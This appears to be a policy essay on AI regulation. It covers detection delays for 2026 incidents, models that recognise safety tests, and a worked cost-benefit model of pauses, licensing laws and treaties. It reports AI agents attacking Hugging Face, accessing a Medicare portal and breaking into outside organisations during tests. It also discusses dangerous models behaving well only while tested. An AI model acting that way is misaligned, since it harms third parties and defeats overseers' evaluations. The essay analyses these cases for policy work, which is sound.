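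Even when the public notices an AI failure, researchers may not learn enough from it. In 2023 the public saw that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, though it did no direct physical harm. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft corrected the problem without publishing a report on its cause. Without that report, other researchers could not study the decisions behind the problem.

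The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, safety measures that postpone the first failure may ensure that a more powerful system causes it. They compare this to a climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so giving it to her makes the fall worse. One reply they consider is that people could learn from a failure and prevent later ones.

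Their argument depends on what counts as the first failure, which they suggest is an event that directly kills 10,000 people or more. Engineers can learn from accidents that kill nobody, so preventing the first large disaster need not delay learning. A safety measure would do the damage they fear only if it also hid small failures, or if people took the absence of large ones as proof of safety.

The chance of a warning depends on how many accidents are catastrophic and how many of the others people notice and act on. If 1 per cent of serious AI accidents are catastrophic, and people learn enough from half of the rest to prevent any catastrophe, the chance that they learn in time is 98 per cent. If 20 per cent are catastrophic, the chance falls to 67 per cent. If 20 per cent are catastrophic and people learn from only a tenth of the rest, it falls to 29 per cent.

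This calculation treats every accident as equally likely to be catastrophic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry about the "first critical try" is that the chance of an accident being catastrophic is close to zero for weak systems, then rises steeply as systems become more capable. If so, people could learn little from a long series of harmless accidents about when the dangerous ones would begin.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

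An incident in July 2026 gives a rough idea of how quickly developers notice what their systems have done. On 11–13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test. According to METR's August review, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, and the 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files although they were supposed to be isolated from one another.

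The other delays were longer.

| Incident | When it happened | When people learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents accessed an Australian Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August and told the government in September |
| Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests | The earliest in April and May | Anthropic disclosed three breaches in July and a fourth in September |

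The dates in the last column measure different things. OpenAI took about a week to discover who was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. In the Medicare case, it took until August to learn of the access, and the government waited even longer. Anthropic's dates are when the public found out, and its staff may have known earlier. All three delays matter to regulators, who can't respond to something that only the developer knows.

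An optimist can take these incidents as the kind of warning people hope for. Nobody died, the companies paused some of their work, and staff found weaknesses they had missed. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, compared with the week it took in July. The company also seems to have been quicker in the next serious case, around 20 September, because its 11-day pause seems to have begun at about the same time.

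A pessimist can point out that in both of the summer cases involving OpenAI, the company learned what its agents had done only afterwards. That is soon enough to repair a website, but too late to stop a system that could copy itself elsewhere within hours, and such a system would also be better at hiding. On this reading, the incidents show that developers gave their models abilities faster than they learned to monitor them. In addition, the victim of the July attack was a technology company, which was well placed to recognise an intrusion.

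The optimist is right if the time to detection keeps falling as models improve, but that would be hard to establish from public reports. They leave out incidents that nobody has detected yet, so they are likely to make detection look faster than it is.

### Models that recognise tests

Developers test models for danger before releasing them, but a dangerous model that recognises a test could behave well until the test is over. Anthropic's July study suggested that Claude Sonnet 4.5 can sometimes detect when it is being tested.

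Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test and behave well during it. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and a test catches nine in ten dangerous models and never fails a safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test half of the time and always behave well when they do, that chance rises to nearly 6 per cent, but the regulator sees the same passing result.

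A model could also cause harm by making the opposite mistake and taking a real computer network for part of a test. For both reasons, people have to watch what models do in ordinary use as well as in tests.

### Rules whose first aim is evidence

Some politicians and researchers want strong evidence of harm before they accept strict AI rules. California Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason in 2024 for vetoing SB 1047, a bill on frontier models. Casper and colleagues reply that too high a standard makes the evidence harder to get, because companies produce much of it and choose what to publish. They want the first rules to make developers produce and share information.

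Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule.

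Their 15 goals include registering frontier models, having outsiders assess them, protecting whistleblowers and reporting serious incidents promptly. In February 2025, they found that only two of the seven jurisdictions they examined, Brazil and the EU, required incident reports. California has since added a similar requirement. Such a requirement would matter most in a case like the Medicare one, where a developer knew of the incident before the government did.

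Written records are especially important to their plan because companies have a reason not to keep them. Lawyers warn businesses that an engineer's email about a possible defect may later help someone sue. If every developer has to record its risks, a careful company is no longer at a disadvantage for doing so, and courts can compare developers' precautions. Outside assessments also guard against relying on a single expert. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of one leading authority on lead in the 1930s came to determine an incorrect safety limit.

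Opponents reply that these duties are a burden and might lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers already promise to do much of this work, and that any later restrictions would be adopted because the evidence persuaded people to adopt them. They call some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the risks. That is plausible for registering a model, but less so for a full outside assessment.

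Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, favour caution but describe AI regulation as an investment that a government can later expand, revise or abandon. They add that the government has to keep monitoring the effects and be willing to reopen its decision. To do that, it needs evidence about both mistakes, and nearly all of the 15 goals concern the risks of AI. A government could adopt them all and still know little about the harm its restrictions were doing. The main exception is the requirement that developers report how people use a released model and with what effects, but under a ban on new releases there would be no new models to report on.

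## A worked comparison of three kinds of restriction

A restriction on AI is worthwhile if what people learn while it lasts outweighs the delay, the benefits they never recover, and the risk that nobody lifts it. One formula can combine all of these. The inputs below are illustrative, and small changes to some of them reverse the conclusion.

### The formula

Suppose safe AI brings benefits worth 1 a year for 50 years (T), and the chance of a catastrophe if AI goes ahead now (p) is 5 per cent. Going ahead is then worth

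(1 − p)T − pL.

The first part is 50 years of benefits times the 95 per cent chance that AI is safe, or 47.5. The second is the expected loss. L is also measured in years of benefits, so an L of 100 means a catastrophe would be as bad as losing 100 years of AI's benefits.

Holding AI back for w years is worth

(1 − r) × [q(1 − p)(T − w)k + (1 − q) × max(0, (1 − p)(T − w)k − pL)].

- (T − w)k is the number of years left after the restriction, times the share of the benefits that people recover.
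- With probability q, people learn whether AI is safe. They then use it only if it is, so they never suffer the loss.
- With probability 1 − q, they learn nothing decisive and face the original gamble with fewer years of benefits ahead. They take it if it is worth more than 0 and otherwise stay out.
- 1 − r multiplies everything, because a restriction that nobody ever lifts brings no benefits, whatever people have learned.

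If A is the value of going ahead and B is the expression in square brackets, holding back is better as long as r is below 1 − A/B. If A is negative, holding back is better for any r, since even a permanent restriction is worth 0.

### Three restrictions

The comparison covers a company pause of about five weeks, a licensing law that delays frontier AI by a year, and a ten-year international ban.

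| Restriction | Years of delay (w) | Chance of decisive knowledge (q) | Share recovered (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pause | 0.1 | 5 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Licensing law | 1 | 50 per cent | 98 per cent |
| International ban | 10 | 80 per cent | 95 per cent |

Under the licensing law with L at 300, the remaining benefits are worth 0.95 × 49 × 0.98 = 45.6 if people learn that AI is safe. If they learn nothing, they go ahead anyway, which is worth 45.6 − 15 = 30.6. The average is 38.1. Going ahead at once is worth 32.5, so the law is worthwhile if r is below 1 − 32.5/38.1, or about 15 per cent.

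The next table gives the highest r at which each restriction still beats going ahead.

| Loss (L) | Value of going ahead now | Company pause | Licensing law | International ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42.5 | 0.4 per cent | 1.4 per cent | Loses even if r is 0 |
| 300 | 32.5 | 2 per cent | 15 per cent | 1.8 per cent |
| 500 | 22.5 | 5 per cent | 32 per cent | 28 per cent |
| 700 | 12.5 | 12 per cent | 56 per cent | 57 per cent |
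| 1,000 | −2.5 | Wins at any r | Wins at any r | Wins at any r |

If repeal is certain, the company pause is worthwhile when L exceeds 38, the licensing law when L exceeds 75, and the ban when L exceeds 285. Above 950, going ahead has negative value. The chance of repeal therefore affects whether restricting AI is worthwhile only when L is moderate, which for the licensing law means between 75 and 950.

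At larger losses, r still affects which restriction to choose. With L at 1,000, the ban is worth 28.9 and the licensing law 22.8 if governments are certain to lift them. But a ban with a 30 per cent chance of never ending is worth only 20.2, less than a licensing law with a 5 per cent chance of never ending.

The formula overstates the value of a company pause in two ways. It assumes that each restriction stops everyone, but a company that pauses alone stops only itself. It also assumes that people who learn nothing will give up AI for good if the gamble looks bad. A company would probably resume, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. With L at 1,000, a five-week pause followed by a resumption is worth about −0.1, instead of the 2.4 the formula gives.

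### Lifting a restriction late

In the formula, r is the chance that people never get the benefits, but many restrictions only delay the benefits by ending late. The licensing law's advantage over going ahead falls by about 0.93 for each year the law outlasts its purpose. When L is 300, that advantage starts at 5.6, so the law can overrun by six years on average before going ahead would have been better. When L is 100, it can overrun by only eight months.

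The earlier estimate was that a US statute has a 50 to 85 per cent chance of still being in force ten years after the reasons for it have gone. That implies an average overrun of at least 5 to 8.5 years, which would use up most or all of the six years. But a licensing law does this damage only if the regulator keeps refusing safe models. If the regulator approves nearly every application, as the American panel on gain-of-function research did, the law can stay in force for decades and do little harm.

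The ban can overrun by only eight months at an L of 300, but by more than nine years at 500. The company pause can overrun by eight months at 300 and two months at 100, which is long compared with the pause.

### A ban that collapses early

An international ban could also end too soon. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause agreed between two rival countries, one six months behind the other. Chips keep accumulating while both comply, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted its research would catch up. The country behind would need 12 months to reach the point where the other stopped if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it restarted after two years.

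Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when a country has less time to respond to it. In Gan's main example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works. These figures come from a stylised model, but both periods are well short of ten years, and of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would run from 2035 to 2040.

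Suppose the ban collapses after 31.8 months. If the chance of learning the truth accrues at a steady rate, an 80 per cent chance over ten years implies a chance of about 35 per cent by the time of the collapse. With k at 98 per cent and L at 300, the collapsed ban is worth 34.3, slightly more than the 33.1 of a ban that ends on time after ten years. With L at 1,000, the collapsed ban is worth 11.6 and the ten-year ban 28.9. Most of that difference comes from the lower chance of learning the truth before the agreement fails. The rest, about 3.8, arises because people who have learned nothing can no longer choose to stay out.

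### Changing the inputs

The licensing law does well at moderate losses largely because its q is high. A 50 per cent chance of decisive knowledge in one year is a generous assumption, given how little the evidence from 2026 shows about controlling much stronger systems. The best reason for it is that developers keep building models under a licensing law and have to test them, whereas a ban leaves researchers with old models. If licensing produced knowledge at the same yearly rate as the ban, its q would be about 15 per cent, and the highest tolerable r at an L of 300 would fall from 15 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

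The ban is even more sensitive. When L is 300, it does worse than going ahead if q is below 76 per cent, even if governments are certain to lift it.

The ban's k of 95 per cent is consistent with the earlier estimate of 50 to 85 per cent for a ten-year halt on training, research and chips. That estimate covered only the first ten years after the halt, while the formula applies k to all forty. If people recover 80 per cent for ten years and everything afterwards, the average is 95 per cent. Across the earlier range, the L at which the ban becomes worthwhile varies only from about 270 to 360.

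The chance of a catastrophe matters more. With p at 10 per cent, the higher of the survey medians mentioned earlier, and L at 300, the licensing law and the ban are both worthwhile as long as r is no higher than about 47 per cent. With p at 1 per cent, neither is worthwhile even if repeal is certain.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) notes that a regulator might greatly overestimate the probability or severity of a disaster. The formula can be used to compare that mistake with its opposite. Suppose L is 300 and one government passes the licensing law because it thinks p is 10 per cent when it is really 1 per cent. Another government lets AI go ahead because it thinks p is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent.

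| Mistake | Loss if repeal is certain | Loss if r is 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating p and passing the law | 0.5 | 9.7 |
| Underestimating p and going ahead | 13.2 | 7.6 |

If repeal is certain, underregulation is by far the worse mistake, as supporters of restriction say. But a 20 per cent chance that the law becomes a permanent ban is enough to make overregulation slightly worse. For a loss of this size, then, the case for erring towards restriction depends on whether governments can be trusted to lift restrictions later.

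### Whose losses count

The value of L depends on what a catastrophe would destroy and on how good AI's benefits would be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) offers a way to estimate the loss. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. If AI's benefits each year were worth as much as everything people consume now, L would be about 180 for the people alive today, or 360 if the benefits were worth half as much.

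Jones also considers people who are not yet born. He values a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so counting one future generation as large as the present one triples the loss, L, to 540. This raises the highest tolerable r for the licensing law from about 6 to 36 per cent. Counting three future generations raises L to 1,260, which makes the value of going ahead negative. Two people who agree about p, q, r and k can therefore still disagree about the law if they count different numbers of future generations.

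People also gain less from extra wealth as they get richer. An earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), models a society deciding how long to use AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction. If an extra dollar loses 1 per cent of its value when people become 1 per cent richer, society should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the dollar loses 2 per cent, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. In the second case, even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life by no more than the value of one year of today's consumption. That limit keeps L at about 180 or more for people alive now, if AI brings them only wealth.

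Longer lives would change this, because they are the same kind of good that extinction destroys. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) assumes that people have 40 years left on average and that safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. In the units used here, L would be about 1.5, far too low to justify any of the three restrictions.

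Bostrom counts only people alive today, and he doesn't offer the 97 per cent figure as a policy. When people can choose the date, waiting is often best because safety research lowers the risk. But one person in forty dies each year in his model, so a year's delay has to cut a 5 per cent risk nearly in half to be worthwhile. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before full use, when researchers can study the actual system. That amounts to pausing when q rises fastest. He also warns that a brief moratorium might turn into a "de facto permaban", the risk that r represents.

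### Four common mistakes

One mistake is to compare one side's worst case with the other's typical case. A supporter of the licensing law could set L at 1,000 and r at 0 and find that the law beats going ahead by 25, while a critic could set L at 100 and r at 100 per cent and find that it loses by 42.5. The usual sign of this mistake is that one outcome has a probability and the other is only called permanent or temporary.

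*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) avoids part of this mistake, because it admits that its proposed ban would forgo useful AI, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian rule, though it expects a greater risk of such rule without a ban. The formula leaves out the risk of authoritarian rule. At an L of 300, the ten-year ban beats going ahead by only 0.6, so it would lose its advantage if it raised the chance of a tyranny as bad as losing 60 years of AI's benefits by 1 percentage point.

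**Counting a loss twice.** The ten years lost to the ban are already counted in w. Someone who also cuts k to 80 per cent because a fifth of the benefits are gone subtracts them twice, and will think the ban needs an L of about 430 instead of 285. Supporters of restriction make the same mistake if they include AI's future benefits in L, because the formula already counts no benefits when AI is dangerous. Growth that would happen without AI shouldn't be counted among AI's benefits either. Houlden (2024), which extends *The A.I. Dilemma*, adds such growth to Jones's model.

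Discounting can lead us to count the same risk twice. In the model in *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient, so a discount rate based on how people actually behave may already include some of the risk that pL subtracts. Bostrom models deaths separately, so he leaves them out of his discount rate.

**Assuming learning without a source for it.** According to Koh and Sanguanmoo, learning was a key reason given in the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. But time alone does not produce knowledge about AI. Anyone estimating q should say who would run which experiments, on which models, and what result would settle the question. If q rises with the length of the pause but nobody can name the experiments, the estimate is probably a guess. Critics make the same mistake when they assume that wider use of AI will reveal a danger in time for people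 to act on it.

It is a mistake to let an unbounded L decide the whole comparison. If L is a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is enough to make the expected value of going ahead negative. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) includes cases in which the future without advanced AI has infinite value, so the planner never builds advanced AI, however long people would survive afterwards. The sign of this mistake is that no plausible change to the other inputs alters the answer. The same mistake can also favour going ahead, because someone who thinks that a permanent ban would forfeit an infinitely valuable future can make r just as decisive.

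Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, similarly object to basing policy on the value of all future generations. They say the argument "overshoots" because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept. They estimate that the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in a nuclear war, pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, and argue that this risk justifies much more government spending on prevention even if only living people count. Counting only living people keeps L finite, so the chance of repeal can still affect the answer.

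## Writing restrictions that can be lifted

When losses are moderate, the case for restricting AI depends on whether governments lift their restrictions in time (r) and how much people then recover (k). Legislators can influence both when they draft a law. Most provisions that make a restriction easier to lift also make it more likely to end too soon.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless legislators renew it. Opponents then only have to block a renewal instead of passing a repeal.

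Texas has reviewed its agencies this way since 1977. According to *The Texas Sunset Review Process* (Mulverhill, 2017), each agency is reviewed about once every 12 years. The agency evaluates itself, a commission's staff investigate and hold hearings, and the legislature votes on a bill to continue the agency. If the bill fails, the agency has a year to wind down.

The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that, after 603 reviews, the legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright (7 per cent of reviews) and another 54 by merging them or moving their work elsewhere. If the legislature abolished outright only bodies that did not deserve to continue, it still kept 30 per cent of the undeserving bodies if one in ten was undeserving, and 65 per cent if two in ten were. The reviews more often led to smaller changes, such as cutting the number of alcohol licences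 and permits from 75 to 36. For AI, a change like that could matter as much as a repeal.

The threat of expiry is also weaker than it looks. When a bill to continue the transport department failed in 2009, and another to continue the medical board failed in 2017, the governor called a special session each time to save the agency.

In Australia, most of the detailed rules that ministers and agencies make expire about ten years after they are registered. Officials can make the same rule again, and the attorney-general can postpone its expiry. Somebody has to look at each rule, but that is usually the department that administers it.

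US surveillance law shows how renewal can become routine. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024, after intelligence officials warned of what they would miss without it. An AI regulator could give similar warnings and would hold much of the evidence. But expiry dates sometimes work. A broad power to demand business records lapsed in March 2020 because the House, the Senate and the president could not agree on a new version.

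A sunset clause can also end a rule that nearly everybody wants. Since 2007, federal rules had required American plants with dangerous chemicals to guard against terrorists. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend them, but one senator blocked a quick vote and the programme lapsed. Inspectors lost their authority over about 3,200 high-risk sites, and plants could no longer use the programme to check new staff against the government's terrorist watch list. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the programme.

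The licensing law from the worked comparison shows when a sunset clause is worth the risk of a lapse. Suppose r is 30 per cent without the clause and 5 per cent with it, but the clause creates a 20 per cent chance that the law lapses before anyone has learned anything.

| Loss (L) | Going ahead now | Law without a sunset clause | Law with a sunset clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 32.5 | 26.7 | 35.5 |
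| 1,000 | −2.5 | 16.0 | 16.8 |

If the loss is the smaller one, the clause turns a bad law into a good one. With the larger loss it makes little difference, and it does more harm than good if the chance of an accidental lapse exceeds about 24 per cent. Legislators could reduce that chance by adding a wind-down year, as Texas does. They could also let only the limits on training expire and keep the duty to report incidents, so that the government would still learn of incidents after a lapse.

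### Written exit conditions

A law can instead set conditions for lifting a restriction. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it.

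Even the signatories disagree about what the statement demands. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The disagreement is largely about r. Russell's description fits if developers could meet the conditions within a few years, but if they never could, the statement amounts to a permanent ban.

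Nobody could tell when either condition had been met, because the wording does not specify which scientists count, how many may dissent, or how to measure public support. Voters might also oppose superintelligence because they feared for their jobs, even after scientists agreed it was safe. According to Hardin, 64 per cent of Americans in the institute's own poll wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable. Many of them might drop their opposition once scientists agreed, but the poll does not show how many.

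A measurable condition would name a test, a pass mark and who would run the test. For instance, a regulator might require independent teams to find at least 95 of 100 faults deliberately hidden in models as strong as those the limit blocks. The regulator might then lift the limit if the teams also ran 3,000 realistic trials of the model without a serious failure. By a standard statistical rule, 3,000 such trials make it unlikely that the rate of serious failures is above one in 1,000.

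In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone could prove a model safe. This is a good objection to a law that demands proof, but regulators of other dangerous technologies accept a small risk. American nuclear regulators, for example, use a benchmark of one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. An AI law could likewise set a tolerable risk and compare it with the risk of prolonging the restriction.

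This answers only part of the objection. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, and testing a pump doesn't make it behave better. But if a model can recognise trials, 3,000 clean ones are weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Developers may also train models to pass the named test without making them safer. Regulators would therefore have to keep changing the test, which would also let them set the pass mark too high for any developer to meet. A law could limit that power by requiring an outside panel to approve any change that makes the test harder.

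### Conditional pauses

A conditional pause begins only when a model shows a dangerous ability. A law might require a developer to stop once its model completes 80 per cent of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, and to resume only after putting adequate safeguards in place. An article in Just Security proposes something similar for releases. Regulators would license large training runs and could halt a model's deployment if its abilities crossed a preset threshold.

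Supporters expect such a pause to attract less opposition, because no company would have to stop anything it is already doing. Researchers would also have stronger models to study when the pause began. A pause tied to a fixed amount of computing power would start earlier and might stop harmless models.

The main danger is that the trigger takes effect too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers, argues that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, they would have to police how people run the model as well as how they train its successors.

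A safety margin helps if progress is steady. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and developers test for it every six, it could nearly triple between tests, so the trigger should be about a third of the dangerous level. But progress can also jump. MIRI's report cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once.

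In 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause under certain conditions. A law would at least take the decision about whether to pause away from the company whose model had met those conditions.

### Staged release and research exemptions

Under staged release, a developer offers a model to a small group first and to more people as evidence accumulates. Lifting the restriction then takes many small decisions, none of which requires new legislation. A law could also let each stage begin automatically unless the regulator objects within, say, 60 days, which is roughly how American drug law worked before 1962.

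Small trials can miss rare faults. A model that fails once in 10,000 uses has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure, but it would fail about 10,000 times a day if people used it 100 million times daily. A capable model may also get out of its test environment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

Exempting safety research from a restriction keeps q, the chance of learning something decisive, from falling. MIRI's draft agreement bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires monitoring above 10²². Most alignment experiments in the August 2026 study would not need an exemption under these limits. Training a small model for 30 minutes on an H100, a common AI chip, takes at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than 1/5,000 of the monitoring threshold.

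The harder cases involve large models and new training methods. The draft lets officials authorise larger runs for safety evaluations, but it also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or cheaper to train. As Nora Belrose pointed out, a method that makes a model safer may also make it more useful. Officials could therefore weaken the ban by approving too much, or stop the research that could end it by approving too little. Publishing the reasons for each refusal would let outsiders see which of these errors officials were making.

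### Keeping later restriction possible

People who oppose restrictions now may still want governments to be able to impose them later. *Radical Optionality*, by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, assumes that AI's benefits will probably outweigh its risks, but also that governments need years to learn how to regulate it. Winter and Bullock therefore propose that governments learn to test models before release, protect whistleblowers and require companies to report on their models. They expect almost all the cost to fall on taxpayers rather than developers.

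Incident reports help with this because they show a regulator what is going wrong before it needs to act. The regulator can also use a register of advanced chips to see whom a limit on training would affect. MIRI's report describes how officials could build one from manufacturers' sales records and check it against satellite images and electricity use. One H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts before cooling, which is hard to hide. Sixteen would be easier to hide because they cost about $500,000 and would fit in an ordinary building. The register would be most complete if governments began recording sales before dealers resold the chips.

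Peter Barnett also expects such measures to cost little today. To keep them from making a halt too easy, a legislature could collect the information now and require a separate vote before anyone used it to stop training.

*Radical Optionality* also recommends legal definitions that regulators can update quickly, so that computing thresholds do not become obsolete. Updating can raise or lower r, depending on whether regulators find it easier to tighten a threshold or relax it.

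In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith favours being able to restrain AI, but he worries that badly run restrictions could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. A mistaken ban could therefore make it harder to pass a necessary one later.

### The commitment problem

If legislators can easily lift a rule, companies can lobby them to lift it while it is still needed. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people act on what they expect a government to do later, whatever it promises now.

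Suppose a developer has to spend $200 million on safeguards to get a licence that would bring in an extra $60 million a year. If it expects the rule to last five years, the licence would bring in $300 million, so it buys the safeguards. If it expects the rule to expire in two years, the licence would bring in only $120 million, so it waits. It also has a reason to spend money opposing renewal. The government then reaches the renewal vote with few licensed developers and little evidence about whether licensing works.

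Developers can also prepare for a fixed expiry date. They could stockpile chips during a pause and start their largest training runs the day it ended, which would make any sudden jump in abilities worse. Lifting the limit in steps would reduce the jump, and tying the date of each step to test results would make it harder to plan around.

Drafting can reduce, but not remove, the conflict between making a restriction binding and keeping it easy to correct. A government can make a restriction hard to lift for the first few years, then let it expire unless renewed. Companies would then have a reason to comply early, and a mistake would not last forever. But each US Congress can repeal laws passed by earlier ones, so a promise not to lift a statute early holds only while a majority supports it. A treaty binds more firmly because one country cannot rewrite it alone, which also makes it harder to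 correct.

### A checklist, applied to MIRI's draft

Eight questions summarize these points, answered here for MIRI's draft agreement, under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence.

| Question | Answer for the draft |
|---|---|
| What happens if nobody acts? | The halt continues, because the agreement is "of unlimited duration" |
| When must somebody review it? | At a conference after three years, and every three years after that |
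| Which written conditions would end it? | None in the articles on revision and duration |
| Who can block its end? | Any member of the Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
| Which research can continue? | Work on specific applications, small training runs, and larger runs that officials exempt |
| Is tightening easier than relaxing? | Yes, because the technical body's head can make urgent security changes alone, though they lapse after 30 days without the council's approval |
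| Who measures what the halt costs? | Nobody has a specific duty to, though officials test models for danger |
| What does it cost to leave? | A year's notice, and the loss of all large clusters of AI chips |

The draft deals with the commitment problem by making the halt very hard to weaken. MIRI's researchers say that requiring consensus protects the halt from short-term pressure, which is a reasonable choice when the possible losses are very large. It also makes r high. Suppose AI proved safe, and each of the two powers independently had a 70 per cent chance of agreeing to end the halt at a given conference. Both would agree 49 per cent of the time, and if the council grew to five members, all five would agree only 17 per cent of the time. Later conferences would give them further chances, but these would not help if the same country objected every time.

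Leaving the agreement would not help a country recover much of what it had lost. A country may withdraw if "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country", wording common in arms treaties. But it must first hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. Other countries may still attack its facilities if they have credible evidence that it is building superintelligence. For its AI industry, k would be close to zero. The drafters intend this because they think superintelligence built by a country outside the agreement would endanger everyone.

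MIRI's report does suggest exit conditions outside the treaty text, including a research field that has been solving alignment problems for years and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. It adds that leaders may want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first, which could prolong the halt long after AI was safe. The drafters could move the safety conditions into the treaty and have the technical body publish before each conference which ones researchers had met and what evidence was missing for the rest. Either power could still refuse to end the halt, but it would have to do so despite a published finding that the conditions had been met.
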